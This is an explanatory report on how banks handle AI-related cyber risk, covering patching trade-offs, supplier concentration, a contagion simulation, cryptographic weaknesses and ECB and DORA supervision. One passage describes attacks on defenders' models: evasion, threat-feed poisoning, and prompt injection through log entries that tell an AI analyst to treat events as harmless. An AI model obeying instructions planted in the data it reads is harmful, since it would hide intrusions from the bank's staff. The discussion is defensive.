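The bank can reduce false alarms by acting only when a second, different signal agrees. If the second check confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about nine true alarms and ten false ones remain. This only works if the two checks make different mistakes. An emergency patch, for example, may make thousands of machines restart and open unusual connections at once, which could set off both checks.

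Whether to block automatically also depends on what the block would cost. If an alarm has probability *p* of being real, blocking makes sense when

*p* × (loss prevented) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a wrong block)

If an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, a block is worthwhile only if the loss it would prevent is more than 99 times the cost of a wrong block. Cutting off an office laptop might cost €200 in lost work and prevent a €50,000 loss, which is 250 times as much, so software can do it without human approval. If stopping a payment server costs €1 million, the prevented loss would have to exceed €99 million, so a person should check the evidence first unless several signals make the alarm far more likely to be real.

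### Why banks hesitate to rely on these tools

*Cyber threat intelligence* is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. Banks use it to decide what to look for. Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, studied why financial firms make little use of AI for this work. They interviewed six specialists in February and March 2025, four from banks and two from consulting firms, and collected 14 survey responses. They also screened 330 publications and found 12 relevant to finance, only one of which reported a pilot or working system.

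Eight of the 14 survey respondents used AI-driven security tools every day, but the interviews suggested that little of this use was for threat intelligence. Banks tested AI features and then went back to fixed rules. Some had bought the features only because they came in a supplier's larger package, and left many of them switched off.

The interviewees gave several reasons. Their data were scattered across old systems, and few people understood both security and machine learning. Auditors wouldn't accept a decision that the bank couldn't explain. Analysts lost interest in a model whose alerts they didn't understand, and one interviewee complained that nobody told the team when a tool had last been retrained. Half of the 14 survey respondents called trust in AI recommendations a major challenge, although ten expected AI tools to dominate financial cybersecurity within five years.

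Karaosman and colleagues also found that employees used public chatbots for small tasks despite their employers' restrictions. An analyst who pastes incident details into one may reveal the bank's weaknesses to an outside company. The researchers recommend an approved tool that removes sensitive data and records its use, because a ban alone doesn't remove the reason analysts turn to chatbots.

The study is better evidence of why some banks hesitate than of how many do, because it had so few participants that one person's answer changes a survey result by seven percentage points. Only eight respondents worked in finance, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The answers also date from a year before Claude Mythos Preview.

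### Attacks on the defenders' own models

Five of the 14 respondents said they had encountered attacks on AI, such as evasion or data poisoning. The survey didn't record how serious these attacks were or which models they targeted. A team leader at one bank's cyber defence centre said the team wouldn't rely on AI for its most important monitoring without clear safeguards against such manipulation.

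Intruders can evade a monitoring model in much the same way that fraudsters evade a fraud model. An intruder who acts like an ordinary employee may stay below the model's alert threshold, and if the model keeps learning from recent activity, slow changes may come to look normal. The bank can compare current behaviour with an older record that the intruder could not have influenced.

Threat feeds, the lists of suspicious addresses and files that organisations share, are outside data that an attacker can try to poison. Suppose a criminal gets the address of a bank's payment processor onto such a list. If the bank automatically blocks every listed address, it will cut off its own processor. Using the list only to rank alerts would limit the harm to a few minutes of an analyst's time.

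An AI analyst that reads logs may be vulnerable to prompt injection, because some of the text in a log comes from outsiders. The log entry for a failed login may include whatever the visitor typed as a username, and that text could be an instruction to treat the event as harmless. There is little public evidence of attackers doing this to banks, but an assistant that reads invoices has the same weakness. A bank can limit the damage by not letting the AI analyst close serious alerts or delete records.

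Karaosman and colleagues recommend sending uncertain results to a person and forbidding AI to block anything without human approval. The second rule suits payment servers but is too strict for ordinary laptops, where a wrong block does little harm and a person may respond too slowly. SANS describes a post-mortem that recommends giving each of a company's own AI agents a named human owner and authorising someone in advance to shut it down.

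### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Defensive software can also fail without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its security software on customers' Windows computers. The software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, including computers at banks, airlines and hospitals.

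CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that could not start could not download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. The file contained new instructions for detecting attacks and did not fix a flaw, so this was not strictly a failed patch, but the incident shows the danger of changing many machines at once. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of the software, but that setting did not cover this kind of file.

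### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether banks and other organisations were patching too fast. Microsoft's email and office services failed on Thursday 12 November, and a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded American flights the next day. JPMorgan Chase had an outage on Monday 16 November. On Tuesday, Apple and Marriott reported problems, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down.

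JPMorgan's outage lasted for hours, and customers reported trouble withdrawing money and completing transactions (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage*). The bank blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and ruled out a cyberattack (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). Customers of other banks also had delays sending money to or from Chase. The company that runs Zelle, a payment service owned by several large banks, said its own network was working.

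Regulators contacted banks to check that they had contained any problems and that no cyberattack was involved, according to Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the government and the main companies affected had found no evidence of an attack or of a link between the outages.

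In October, AI helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. In the clearest official statement about patching, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after organisations patched those flaws. "That is what has happened at the NSA today," he said. The NSA said only that the network had gone offline during scheduled maintenance.

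The evidence about the banks is weaker. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team who linked the "banking outages" to badly installed patches. Forlini and Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, both cite a Washington Sun report that banks and the NSA gave the same explanation, so the two articles don't confirm it independently. JPMorgan's public statement is consistent with a faulty patch, since a patch can introduce a bug, but the bank did not mention a patch.

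Microsoft's outage came partly from a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing over the summer. Microsoft said AI had not caused the outage but did not immediately explain what the fix was for. The outages could be technically unrelated and still share a broader cause if several organisations were changing their systems faster than they could test them. This would explain the NSA's case but is only a plausible guess for most of the others.

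### More patches and less time to test them

Banks are under pressure to patch their software. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the security company Qualys, cited by Reuters. In October, Bank of America disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model, Forlini reports.

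Two weeks before JPMorganChase's outage, the bank's *200 days into the frontier* warned that companies were finding flaws much faster than they could fix them and that serious flaws were already setting off urgent, large-scale repairs. It also called complexity itself a security risk. Complexity is a reason to patch cautiously too, because the more systems depend on one another, the harder it is to predict what a change will break.

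A small chance of failure per update adds up over many updates. If each update has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a serious outage, a bank that installs 20 a year has a 4% chance of at least one such outage that year, and a bank that installs 400 has a 55% chance. One update can fix hundreds of flaws, so a twentyfold rise in flaws doesn't require twenty times as many updates, but a larger update also changes more of the system.

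Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that companies often install emergency patches within hours, without full testing, in components that everything else depends on. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the disruption should ease once companies have fixed the underlying problems, and compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs before it collapses. That comparison holds only if the number of flaws left to fix falls, and it may not, because banks keep writing new software and better models may find flaws that today's models miss.

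### How long to test a patch

A bank has to weigh the outage that a bad patch might cause against the attack that might come while it tests the patch. All the figures in the table are invented. An outage costs €10 million and a break-in €50 million. The daily chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaw is 0.2% for a system open to the internet and 0.02% for an internal one.

| Testing time | Chance that the patch causes an outage | Expected cost, internet-facing system | Expected cost, internal system |
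|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| 1 day | 2% | €300,000 | €210,000 |
| 3 days | 1% | €400,000 | €130,000 |
| 7 days | 0.8% | €780,000 | €150,000 |

The bank should test the patch for one day on the internet-facing system and three days on the internal one. If attackers are already using the flaw and the daily chance of a break-in rises to 1%, testing for one day brings the expected cost to €700,000, so the bank should patch at once.

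Most flaws are less urgent. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck told Reuters that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 (1.4%) of 100,000 flaws published in 2026. Some exploitation goes unnoticed, and a bank can't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit. But it can start by patching flaws that already have a public exploit or are in software exposed to the internet. JPMorganChase also advises against treating every problem as equally urgent.

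### Staged rollout, rollback and planned downtime

In a *staged rollout*, the bank installs a patch on a few machines, watches them, and then continues with larger groups. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The method works well for faults that appear immediately, but it would probably not have caught the defect in Microsoft's fix, which took months to cause an outage. It also leaves the last machines vulnerable for longer, so the bank should shorten the stages for a flaw that attackers are already using.

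*Rollback* means returning to the previous version when a patch fails. This restores the service but also the flaw, so the bank may have to block outside access to the system in the meantime. It also needs a way to restore machines that won't start. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* that the Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, wants firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. Its chairman, Andrew Bailey, warned in August that faster patching could create operational problems unless firms adapted how they test changes and recover from failures.

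A bank can also announce that a service will close for an hour while it installs a patch. Crisanto and colleagues cite the Institute of International Finance, an industry association that wants people to accept more planned downtime as a sign of responsible security. The banks it represents would benefit from that tolerance, but the argument is sound because an hour's closure at three on a Sunday morning, with staff ready to reverse the change, does less harm than an unexpected failure on a Monday. South Korea's promise of lower penalties for minor errors caused by rapid patching follows similar reasoning.

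Crisanto and colleagues also report that supervisors' responses to AI agents include human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop an agent. Approval is useful only if the person giving it can judge the consequences. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". For a payment server, the approval screen should list the services that depend on it, the test results and the time needed to reverse the change.

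## Shared suppliers, models and encryption as common points of failure

A bank can test its own patches and install them in stages, but it has little control over how its suppliers test and release theirs. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers at so many organisations at once because they all used the same security software.

### How one supplier's failure spreads

*Concentration risk* is the danger that many banks fail together because they rely on the same supplier or software. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of a serious outage in any year. If each bank runs its own system, about one has an outage each year, and the other 99 can keep working. If all 100 rent the same system, the average is still one outage a year, but all 100 banks go down together about once a century. A bank cannot detect this difference from its own records, because its own risk is 1% either way.

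An outage can also harm banks that don't use the failed supplier, because banks rely on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. Suppose Bank A has €100 million available, expects €500 million from Bank B by noon, and owes Bank C €450 million that afternoon. If B's supplier fails and B can't pay, A is €350 million short. A is still solvent, because B owes it the money, but it has to borrow or pay C late. One bank can usually find a lender, but if 50 banks need one at once and nobody knows which of them the attackers have reached, the central bank may have to lend to them. Customers who couldn't access their money may also withdraw it when the service returns.

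If a shared fraud model goes down, each bank that uses it must hold payments or let them through unchecked. If the model normally catches 140 frauds among a bank's million daily payments, holding every payment would stop the bank's business, and letting them all through would allow 140 more frauds a day. Holding only large payments to new payees would be a better fallback, but the bank has to prepare that rule beforehand. If an attacker corrupts the model instead, it keeps producing scores, so the bank may not realise it needs a fallback.

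This is why Adrian and colleagues worry more about how far and fast an attack spreads than about new types of attack. Simultaneous outages at many banks could block payments and damage confidence in the whole system. Faults in Britain's system for large payments in 2023 and the euro area's in February 2025 support this part of their argument. Neither was an attack, but both spilled over into core financial markets. They show how a payment failure spreads, but not how likely AI is to cause such a failure.

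The IMF note also distinguishes shared software from shared providers. A bank can patch its own copy of a common program even if others don't, but when a cloud company fails, the bank can only wait or switch. Supervisors have few standard measures of how much banks depend on each provider. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for European authorities to act on poor patching by large technology companies, a problem that a single bank can do little about.

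Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, found that some financial firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI and had gaps in their contingency plans. Suppliers often build AI into larger software packages, so a bank may depend on a model without knowing which one.

### A simulated attack on an AI supplier

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) uses only artificially generated data to simulate how an attack on one AI supplier might spread through a banking system. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software to banks.

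The simulated system has 60 suppliers and 220 banks, 13 of them very large. It links suppliers to the banks they serve, banks to each other through 1,400 financial exposures such as loans, and each bank to its customers. The average bank uses 11 suppliers. The median supplier serves 32 banks, but the largest serves 194.

Each run starts with one compromised supplier and lasts 25 to 30 days. A compromised supplier can infect any other supplier with which it shares at least one bank. If a healthy supplier has *n* compromised neighbours, its chance of infection that day is

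1 − (1 − *α*)^*n*, with *α* = 0.10

A supplier's chance of being compromised is 10% with one compromised neighbour and 65% with ten. Each compromised supplier has an 18% chance of recovering each day and, once recovered, is immune.

The program next works out the damage to the banks. A bank's impairment, *x*, runs from 0 (normal) to 1. Each compromised supplier has a daily chance, *h*, of raising it by a random amount between 0.10 and 0.35:

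*h* = *β* × (*s*/*A*) × (0.5 + *d*), with *β* = 6

Here *s* is the bank's exposure to that supplier, *A* is its assets, and *d* is its dependence on AI, from 0 to 1. If a bank has the average dependence of 0.46 and its exposure is 5% of its assets, *h* is about 29%. Its impairment then rises by an average of 0.065 a day and reaches 0.40 in about six days.

At 0.40, the bank begins to pass losses to its counterparties, such as banks that have lent to it. A counterparty with an exposure of *w* loses

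*w* × *η* × *x*, with *η* = 0.55

If the impaired bank has defaulted, *x* counts as 1. A counterparty defaults when its losses exceed 94% of its capital. For example, a bank with $100 billion in assets and a capital ratio of 13.5% can lose about $12.7 billion without defaulting. If it has lent $20 billion to a bank with an impairment of 0.6, it loses $6.6 billion and survives. With two such loans, it loses $13.2 billion and defaults.

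The table gives averages from 150 runs.

| Importance of the first supplier attacked | Suppliers compromised at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that default | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Medium | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Low | 6 | 12 | 0 | About zero |

The average loss of $1,612 billion is about a quarter of the simulated banks' combined capital. Attacking two of the most important suppliers at once raised the average loss to $3,021 billion. Attacking ten minor suppliers impaired only about 27 banks and caused almost no loss. When suppliers took twice as long to patch, an attack on an important supplier impaired 152 banks instead of 128, and the average loss rose by 45%.

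### Which results depend on assumed data

The dollar figures depend almost entirely on Leytes's assumptions, and Leytes warns against reading any of them as a forecast for a real institution. The infection rate is one example. A supplier has an average of *k* = 41 neighbours and a daily recovery chance of *γ* = 0.18, so Leytes estimates that early in an outbreak each compromised supplier infects

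*R*₀ = *αk*/*γ* = 0.10 × 41/0.18 ≈ 23

others. The outbreak grows whenever *R*₀ is above 1, which requires a daily infection chance of only about 0.4%. But two suppliers don't infect each other merely because they have a customer in common. Leytes accepts that real attackers would need something like shared code or a shared login system.

The simulated losses between banks are probably also too high. A bank whose fraud model has failed still owes what it borrowed and can usually repay it, yet in the simulation its lenders lose a third of their money once its impairment reaches 0.6. The published algorithm also has no step in which a bank recovers, changes supplier or borrows from a central bank.

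In the main runs, however, customers never withdraw their deposits. When Leytes gave each customer of an impaired bank a 0.5% daily chance of withdrawing, the 95th-percentile loss rose by about 18%. The simulation also treats an outage, a corrupted model and a data theft the same way, although a bank would notice an outage much sooner than the other two.

Large suppliers are more dangerous here partly by assumption, because Leytes gave a few suppliers most of the links. But the average loss from the top group was 8.3 times that from the middle group, although the top group's suppliers were only 3.1 times as critical by Leytes's score. The top group's additional customers included more of the largest banks. The exact ratio would change with real data, but the result is a good reason for supervisors to record which banks use a supplier as well as how many.

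Leytes also trained a model to predict which suppliers would set off such a cascade. It ranked a dangerous supplier above a harmless one 82% of the time, compared with 74% for ranking suppliers only by their ties to the largest banks. The training labels were artificial too, so the model may do worse on real suppliers.

### When a government cuts off a model

A government order can also cut a bank off from a supplier whose service is working normally. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals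 living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws. Crisanto and colleagues report that on 26 June the government allowed about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and general access returned the next day, 19 days after the cut-off. For the last few of those days, some American banks had access to a defensive tool that foreign banks could not use.

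There is no public evidence that the interruption led to a break-in. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few banks could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The same order would do more harm to a bank that had spent a year building its code checks around one model.

On 24 June, while the order was still in force, Therese McCarthy Hockey of APRA called frontier AI a "sovereign access risk". She said a foreign regulator's decision could disrupt a critical process or cyber defence just as an outage could. She told boards to ask who controls access to each model they use, where it runs, and what they would do if they lost it.

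Adding a second American supplier only partly solves the problem. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. An open-weight model on the bank's own computers would avoid this risk, but the bank would have to maintain it and accept somewhat weaker results. The bank could test a substitute by planting 20 known flaws in a copy of its software and having both models look for them. If the main model finds 18 and the substitute finds 13, the bank has a rough estimate of how many more flaws it would miss after switching.

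A model may behave differently when it returns after an interruption. Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Those requests went to an older model instead. A bank that uses a model to search its own code for flaws should therefore repeat its tests after an interruption.

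### Large banks, small banks and poorer countries

Early access to a frontier model is of limited use to a bank that doesn't write its own software. Dortch (2026), in *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide*, writes that small American banks lack the developers and software teams that large ones have. They rely on outside companies, including the *core processor* that runs their accounts, to find and fix flaws and warn them in time. Dortch advises banks to ask these companies whether AI features are already active in their systems and whether they will give notice before turning on more.

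Small banks can benefit when a large bank finds a flaw in software they share and the maker fixes it for everyone. But the fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers, so a small bank that takes six weeks to install it may be in more danger than before the flaw was found. APRA expects firms with early access to share what they learn with their peers and suppliers. Warning the core processor before the fix is public would probably help small banks most, since they can't repair its software themselves.

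The European Central Bank raised similar concerns in November. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) reports the ECB's view that unequal access to advanced models puts even banks with strong security at risk.

Adrian and colleagues expect the gap to be wider between countries. Banks in poorer countries use much of the same global software as banks elsewhere, but have fewer security staff and often rely on small suppliers that patch slowly. The researchers suggest that AI may be less effective against these suppliers' custom-built systems, but this seems to conflict with their warning about flaws in specialised code.

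Australia's markets regulator, ASIC, warned in August that the country's financial system is "only as resilient as its weakest link". In Leytes's simulation, though, attacks on ten minor suppliers did far less damage than an attack on one that served most of the banks, which suggests that some weak links matter more than others. Supervisors still can't ignore small firms, because an attacker may be able to use a small firm's connections to get into a larger one.

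### Encryption that all banks share

Banks have less choice of encryption than of suppliers, because a bank must use the same methods as its customers' phones and other banks to communicate with them. Much of this communication depends on *public-key cryptography*, in which each party has a public key and a matching secret key. A bank's website uses it to prove its identity and set up a private connection, and a customer's phone uses it to sign a payment.

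The method depends on a calculation that is easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 takes a moment, but finding the two factors from 3,233 takes some trial and error. For a suitable number of about 600 digits, no publicly known way of finding the factors is practical on today's computers.

Someone who found a shortcut for solving the mathematical problem behind a cryptographic method might be able to read intercepted messages or forge the signature on a payment, depending on the method. Buying software from two companies would not protect a bank if both products used the same mathematics. The expected threat has long been a powerful quantum computer, which could solve some of these problems quickly. *Post-quantum cryptography* runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that researchers believe a quantum computer couldn't solve quickly either.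 The American standards agency, NIST, has published standards for it.

### The announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and fixing one program would not remove them.

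The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had already told the US government, which referred to the findings on 2 December when it urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. They also said the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind several of those standards.

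CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) describes the statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse. Outsiders can't check that without the details. The companies' plans are better evidence of how urgent they think the problem is. They had expected to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years, but now aim to do it in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

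### What banks can conclude

The announcement weakens the case for waiting until a powerful quantum computer is close, because AI has found weaknesses in current encryption methods without one. It gives banks no reason to stop online payments or to assume that criminals can now read their messages. The companies did not disclose how much computing power an attack would need.

Keeping the weaknesses secret protects banks only until someone else finds them, and other researchers now know they exist. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

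Some data need protection long before anyone can break the encryption, because an attacker can copy encrypted files now and read them later. Suppose a bank's mortgage records must stay private for 20 years, and the bank needs three years to change its encryption. Records it sends just before the change must stay unreadable until 23 years from now. Changing sooner protects the records sent after the change, but not copies already stolen. A forged payment signature works only while the bank still accepts the old signature method, so completing the change removes that danger.

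Because the companies named no algorithms, a bank can't start by replacing the weak ones. It first has to map where it uses cryptography, including in suppliers' products and old archives. APRA had already asked Australian firms in June to start such a map. Australia's cybersecurity agency recommends having a plan by the end of 2026 and beginning the change by the end of 2028. A bank could follow that advice and still begin the change 18 months after Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish theirs. Many banks will be unable to match the AI companies' timetable because they have older systems and more partners, but they can start mapping now.

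A bank can't switch to a new encryption method alone, because both ends of a connection have to support it. In the meantime, the bank can combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Eventually, it has to refuse connections that offer only the old method, which may cut off customers with old phones and suppliers that haven't upgraded.

If every bank adopts the same new encryption standards, they will all depend on the same mathematics again. A bank can prepare for another weakness by keeping its encryption in one component that all its programs use. It could then replace the encryption method in that component and test the change, instead of rewriting hundreds of programs.

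## The European Central Bank's demand for action plans

A bank that wants to patch faster or change its encryption must decide which systems come first, who is responsible and how much to spend. On 7 July 2026, the ECB asked the chief executives of the roughly 110 large euro-area banks it directly supervises to set out such decisions in an action plan by 31 October.

### What the ECB asked for

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, explained the request in the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). She called the faster discovery and exploitation of software flaws a long-term shift rather than a problem with any single tool. But she wrote that these developments "do not introduce entirely new risks" and that they increase the speed and scale of existing ones.

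Adrian and colleagues took much the same view in their IMF note, and it leads to the same familiar remedies. Buch did not specifically ask banks to address payments crafted to evade a fraud model, or instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads. A bank could therefore act on every point in the table and still leave its models poorly protected.

| Timing | Area | Examples of what the plan might include |
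|---|---|---|
| Short term | Exposed systems | List all software, including open-source parts, and first fix whatever the internet can reach |
| Short term | Patching | Scan for flaws, hire enough staff for more frequent patches, and agree rules for emergency changes |
| Short term | Monitoring | Watch logins, application records and network traffic more closely |
| Short term | Money, training and suppliers | Check whether budgets are sufficient and whether suppliers can patch faster too |
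| Structural | Layers of defence | Divide networks, verify every user and device, and replace technology that its maker no longer supports |
| Structural | Recovery | Test backups, rehearse very fast attacks and supplier outages, and share information with other banks |

Buch also told banks to fix without delay related weaknesses that supervisors had already found, for example in on-site inspections or the ECB's 2024 cyber-resilience stress test. Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. A deficiency can range from an incomplete record to a flaw that would let an attacker in, so the 92% figure doesn't show how many banks an attacker could break into.

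In return, the ECB postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It also offered to consider, case by case, adjusting inspections and the deadlines for less relevant repairs. The postponement frees some staff in the autumn, but the questionnaire will now arrive while banks are carrying out their plans.

Each bank sends its plan to its Joint Supervisory Team, the group of ECB and national officials who oversee that bank. The team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors its progress. The ECB also compares the plans and has promised to share its conclusions.

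Buch left encryption for a separate letter but wrote that the move to post-quantum methods "must start now". She wrote this five months before Anthropic and OpenAI announced that AI had found weaknesses in existing methods.

### What DORA already requires

The letter relies on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. *Operational resilience* is a bank's ability to keep critical services running, or restore them, during a disruption. As a regulation, DORA applies directly in every member state.

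DORA's risk management rules make a bank's board ultimately responsible for technology risk. The bank must keep an inventory of its systems, protect them, detect problems and have tested recovery plans. More detailed rules under DORA require it to scan the systems behind its critical or important functions for flaws at least once a week, set its own deadlines for installing patches and decide who steps in when staff miss one.

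DORA sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A bank has to send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after noticing it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

If staff notice an intruder at 9 a.m. on Monday and classify the incident as major at 3 p.m., the bank must notify its supervisor by 7 p.m. that day. If it sends the notification at 7 p.m., the intermediate report is due by 7 p.m. on Thursday. Intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, so the first notification comes too late to help contain the intrusion, but it may let the authorities warn other banks.

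Banks must test all systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. The authorities also select larger or riskier institutions for *threat-led penetration testing*, in which specialists imitate real attackers against the institution's live systems. These tests take place at least every three years. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 200-fold between tests three years apart.

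The rules on suppliers are meant to keep a bank responsible for the technology it outsources. A bank must keep a register of its technology contracts, and contracts for important services must give it the right to inspect the supplier and a way to leave. The ESRB warns that these registers may miss suppliers further down the chain, including the open-source components that other software depends on. Some institutions don't have to keep a register, so supervisors can't combine the registers into a complete map.

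DORA also gives European authorities some power over the suppliers themselves. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designate the technology companies that matter most to finance as critical providers. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The ESAs can inspect these companies, recommend changes and fine those that refuse to cooperate. If a company ignores a recommendation, supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of its service, though that would be hard to do if a bank runs its payments on the company's cloud.

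### What the letter adds without new rules

A bank that already complied with DORA would have had an inventory, patch deadlines and tested recovery plans before July. The ECB's demand added a deadline, a document that each bank has to defend, and a comparison with other banks. The ECB also told boards which parts of DORA to work on first. In *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, the law firm A&O Shearman calls the demand a material escalation of what supervisors expect.

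DORA doesn't set a number of days for installing a patch, so a supervisor who finds a six-week delay has to argue that six weeks was too long for that flaw at that bank. If the bank promised seven days in its own action plan, the supervisor only has to ask why it took six weeks. The ECB can also use its annual review of each bank to order improvements or require more capital.

### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

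The ESRB published a formal warning about AI and cyber risk on the same day as the letter. It had rated the risk of a cyber incident disrupting the whole financial system as "elevated" in March and raised the rating to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) explains that security researchers who find a serious flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and give it about 90 days to write a patch before publishing the details. Banks built their procedures around this delay. The ESRB argues that if AI finds many critical flaws at once and attackers can exploit them within hours, banks no longer have time to assess each flaw and test each patch separately. Many banks could face this problem at the same time,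 and the ESRB considers no existing framework fully effective against that.

The ESRB describes two imbalances besides attackers' short-term advantage over defenders. Well-equipped institutions can cope better than others, and European banks may not get access to the newest models because almost all leading AI developers are outside the EU. The ESRB wants measures that secure access for the whole EU, because limiting access to some countries or types of institution would divide the single market.

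In the accompanying report, the ESRB points out that developers had trained the spring 2026 models mainly to write good code rather than to find flaws in it. It is reasonable to infer that models trained specifically to find flaws could do better, though the report includes no test of this.

The ESRB's report also includes three hypothetical scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. In the mildest, criminals use AI to attack smaller banks, other lenders and cryptocurrency firms. Most of the banks suffer minor losses, but one fails and the authorities have to take charge of it. Several cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt. No single attack threatens the financial system, but customers gradually lose trust in the weaker firms.

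The ESRB's warning is not binding, and its requests are mainly for authorities. The ESRB asks supervisors to include AI-driven attacks in their inspections and stress tests, make sure that boards take the risk seriously, and cooperate across borders. It also asks companies and public bodies that run payment systems to review their defences. It will reassess the risk every quarter.

The ESRB also argues that banks can't solve the problem without AI developers, software makers, security companies and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. But the letter set a 2026 deadline only for banks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software and connected devices to deal with flaws throughout a product's life, but it doesn't fully apply until December 2027, more than a year after banks had to submit their plans.

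### The options from the three supervisory authorities

The ESAs endorsed the ESRB's warning in July, according to GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks*. They then published *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (ESAs, 2026) on 31 July, a statement for financial firms of every size and their national supervisors. They wanted those supervisors to take a similar approach, so that a bank in one country wouldn't face much stricter demands than a similar bank in another.

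The ESAs group their suggestions under prevention, detection and management. For prevention, a firm might automate patches for high-risk systems and eventually for its backup systems. It might also protect its source code more carefully, because an AI model can search leaked code for flaws. For detection, it could scan continuously and plant decoys to reveal an intruder. For management, it could prepare for several systems to fail at once and make sure an attack on the main systems can't also destroy the backups.

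These are examples, and the ESAs state that they add no requirements. A firm should choose measures that suit its size, risks and complexity, a principle already in DORA. This gives small firms useful freedom but makes it harder to show that a firm has done too little.

The authorities have also asked the critical technology providers how they are handling AI-related risks. The answers will influence which providers the ESAs examine in 2027 and what they look for.

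### A weak and a strong plan entry for patching

The entries and figures in the following table are invented for illustration. Both entries are promises to speed up patching, but a supervisor could check only the second.

| Part of the entry | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Assets covered | All relevant systems | 340 servers that the internet can reach and 60 that process payments, including those run by suppliers |
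| Deadline | As soon as possible, according to risk | 48 hours from the patch's release if attackers already use the flaw, seven days for other critical flaws |
| Owner | The IT department | The head of infrastructure, who may close a service to meet the deadline |
| Exception rule | Exceptions where necessary | The chief risk officer approves each one for at most 14 days, with another control in place |
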